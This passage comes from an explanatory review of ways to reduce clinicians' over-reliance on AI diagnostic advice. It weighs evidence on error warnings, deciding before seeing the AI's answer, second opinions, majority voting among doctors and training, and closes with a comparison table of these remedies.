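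*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians and describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data don't support this very well. People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed its confident mistakes slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, but the difference could be chance. Both groups followed those mistakes more often than people who saw neither figure. The people without AI took part in a separate batch, so the comparison with them wasn't fully randomised.

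#### Warnings about errors

The wording of an accuracy figure may also matter. Behzad and colleagues told participants that the AI was right 80% of the time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared that kind of statement with a warning that an AI was wrong 20% of the time, and with giving no information. Its 175 participants were students who imagined they were clinicians and looked for signs of a fictitious disease in tissue samples. The paper concludes that warning people about errors reduces how much of an AI's bias they adopt.

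Telling doctors how thoroughly the system has been tested could also help. In their experiments on a fictitious disease, Vinas and colleagues didn't say whether the AI was validated or experimental, and they think the doctors probably assumed it was validated. The ICU doctors who refused most of the dangerous doses knew that their system was unproven. The experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute the refusals to this disclosure, but adding a line about testing to the screen would take little effort.

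### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it, and she will notice if she later changes her mind. Some doctors do this without instruction. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), eight of 29 participants kept the AI off most of the time and turned it on briefly for each image.

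The best test of the idea with an LLM is the trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Whether physicians saw the AI's opinion first made no significant difference to their overall score. However, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient.

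This isn't strong evidence against having physicians decide before they see the AI's advice, because the researchers added no deliberate errors to that advice and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians did with its help. Seeing good advice early is bound to look helpful. A fair test would include enough wrong advice to show whether deciding first protects against it.

Among the physicians who decided first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were by a single point out of four. Without a similar count for the other group, these counts don't show that deciding first made the drops fewer or smaller.

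Other experiments suggest that recording a decision before seeing the AI's advice offers limited protection. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* all decided first, yet wrong advice lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points, while correct advice raised it by only three. They adopted few of the AI's correct suggestions, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Outside medicine, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that the timing of the advice made no significant difference and that people did worse with wrong advice either way.

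The habit is useful in practice because it lets a hospital count how often clinicians change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's. In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors with the AI's help and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so the clinicians must have changed their minds for some other reason. Only the other 13 changes could have come from following wrong AI advice.

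Deciding first works best if the doctor doesn't show the AI her answer. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, the LLM was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's diagnoses, but its answers still tended to match the physician's. The doctor can avoid this by entering only the facts of the case and comparing the two diagnoses herself. Physicians who decided first took only about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance.

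### Second opinions

An AI can serve as a second opinion that criticises the doctor's reasoning as well as giving its own answer. Everett and colleagues' system listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and commented on both sets of diagnoses. Physicians who received this after deciding for themselves improved from 75% to 82%. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians with the same cases. The structured comparison may explain the difference, but the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with LLMs. This kind of system seems to increase beneficial changes of mind, but nobody has shown that it reduces harmful ones.

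A second opinion from a colleague can help because the colleague may not make the same mistake. In the pathology study, majority decisions by several doctors who had each used AI reflected more appropriate reliance on it than one doctor's decisions did.

The arithmetic shows why voting can help on both sides of the test. Suppose three doctors start with the same diagnosis, and each independently accepts a contrary AI suggestion with probability q. The majority accepts it with probability

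$$3q^2(1 - q) + q^3$$

The doctor in the example of 1,000 cases accepted 40% of the suggestions that would mislead her and 60% of those that would correct her. With three such doctors, the majority would accept about 35% and 65%. Harmful switches would fall from 28 to about 25, and beneficial ones would rise from 102 to about 110.

The same formula shows how voting can backfire. If a wrong suggestion persuades 60% of doctors, it will persuade the majority in about 65% of groups of three. The formula also assumes that the doctors decide independently, which is unlikely when they all read the same fluent explanation. A colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer would be a better check, but she would need time to examine the case properly, and the emergency doctor may not be able to wait.

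### Training

Hospitals can train physicians without changing the software, but there is little evidence that training prevents harmful switches. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. The later traffic-light trial required at least 10 hours of training, including practice in evaluating an LLM's output, and the physicians still benefited from warnings. Other safeguards are evidently still needed after training, though neither trial had an untrained group to show whether the training helped.

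Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust an AI more through exposure than through explanation. They note that the helpful displays in the income experiment improved people's decisions without making them feel that they understood the AI any better. Participants practised on 10 cases and learned after every decision whether they had been right. However, every group had the same practice and feedback, so the experiment didn't test the effect of exposure.

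Feedback on patient outcomes isn't always enough. The doctors in experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the outcomes of 60 patients in turn and still believed the AI's useless labels. They had no easy way to see what would have happened under a different decision. Training could supply that comparison, for example by showing doctors real cases where the AI was wrong, with the results of both following and overruling it. It should also include cases where overruling the AI was the mistake, or doctors may learn to distrust everything it displays.

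### Comparison of the remedies

None of these remedies has clearly passed the two-sided test with clinicians.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the AI to express doubt (BODHI) | Two small LLMs asked far more questions; no clinicians took part | Low for the developer, but doctors must answer the questions | Doctors may learn to ignore constant hedging |
| Withholding doubtful answers | 259 clinicians; accuracy was 55%, against 50% with wrong predictions shown and 62% without AI | The system needs reliable confidence figures, and doctors lose some correct answers | More missed treatment than without AI |
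| Traffic-light warning with overall accuracy | 72 physicians; score rose by 7.6 points when half the cases had planted errors | Three extra LLM ratings for each answer | False alarms when the AI is usually right; mistakes that all the raters share |
| Overall accuracy alone | No significant gain in an experiment with lay people | Almost none | It can't show which answers are wrong |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Lay people scored 3.5 points higher than those without AI, on a non-medical task | Hospitals must collect and update local results | People follow confident mistakes more often |
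| Deciding first | 70 physicians; no significant difference in overall score | About a minute per case | Doctors may cling to a wrong first answer, and an AI that sees it may repeat it |
| Majority vote among doctors | One pathology study found more appropriate reliance on AI | Several doctors' time | It backfires if the wrong answer persuades most of them |
| Training | Trained physicians still followed planted errors; no comparison with untrained ones | 10 to 20 hours per physician in the Pakistani trials | General distrust of AI, if the training covers only its mistakes |
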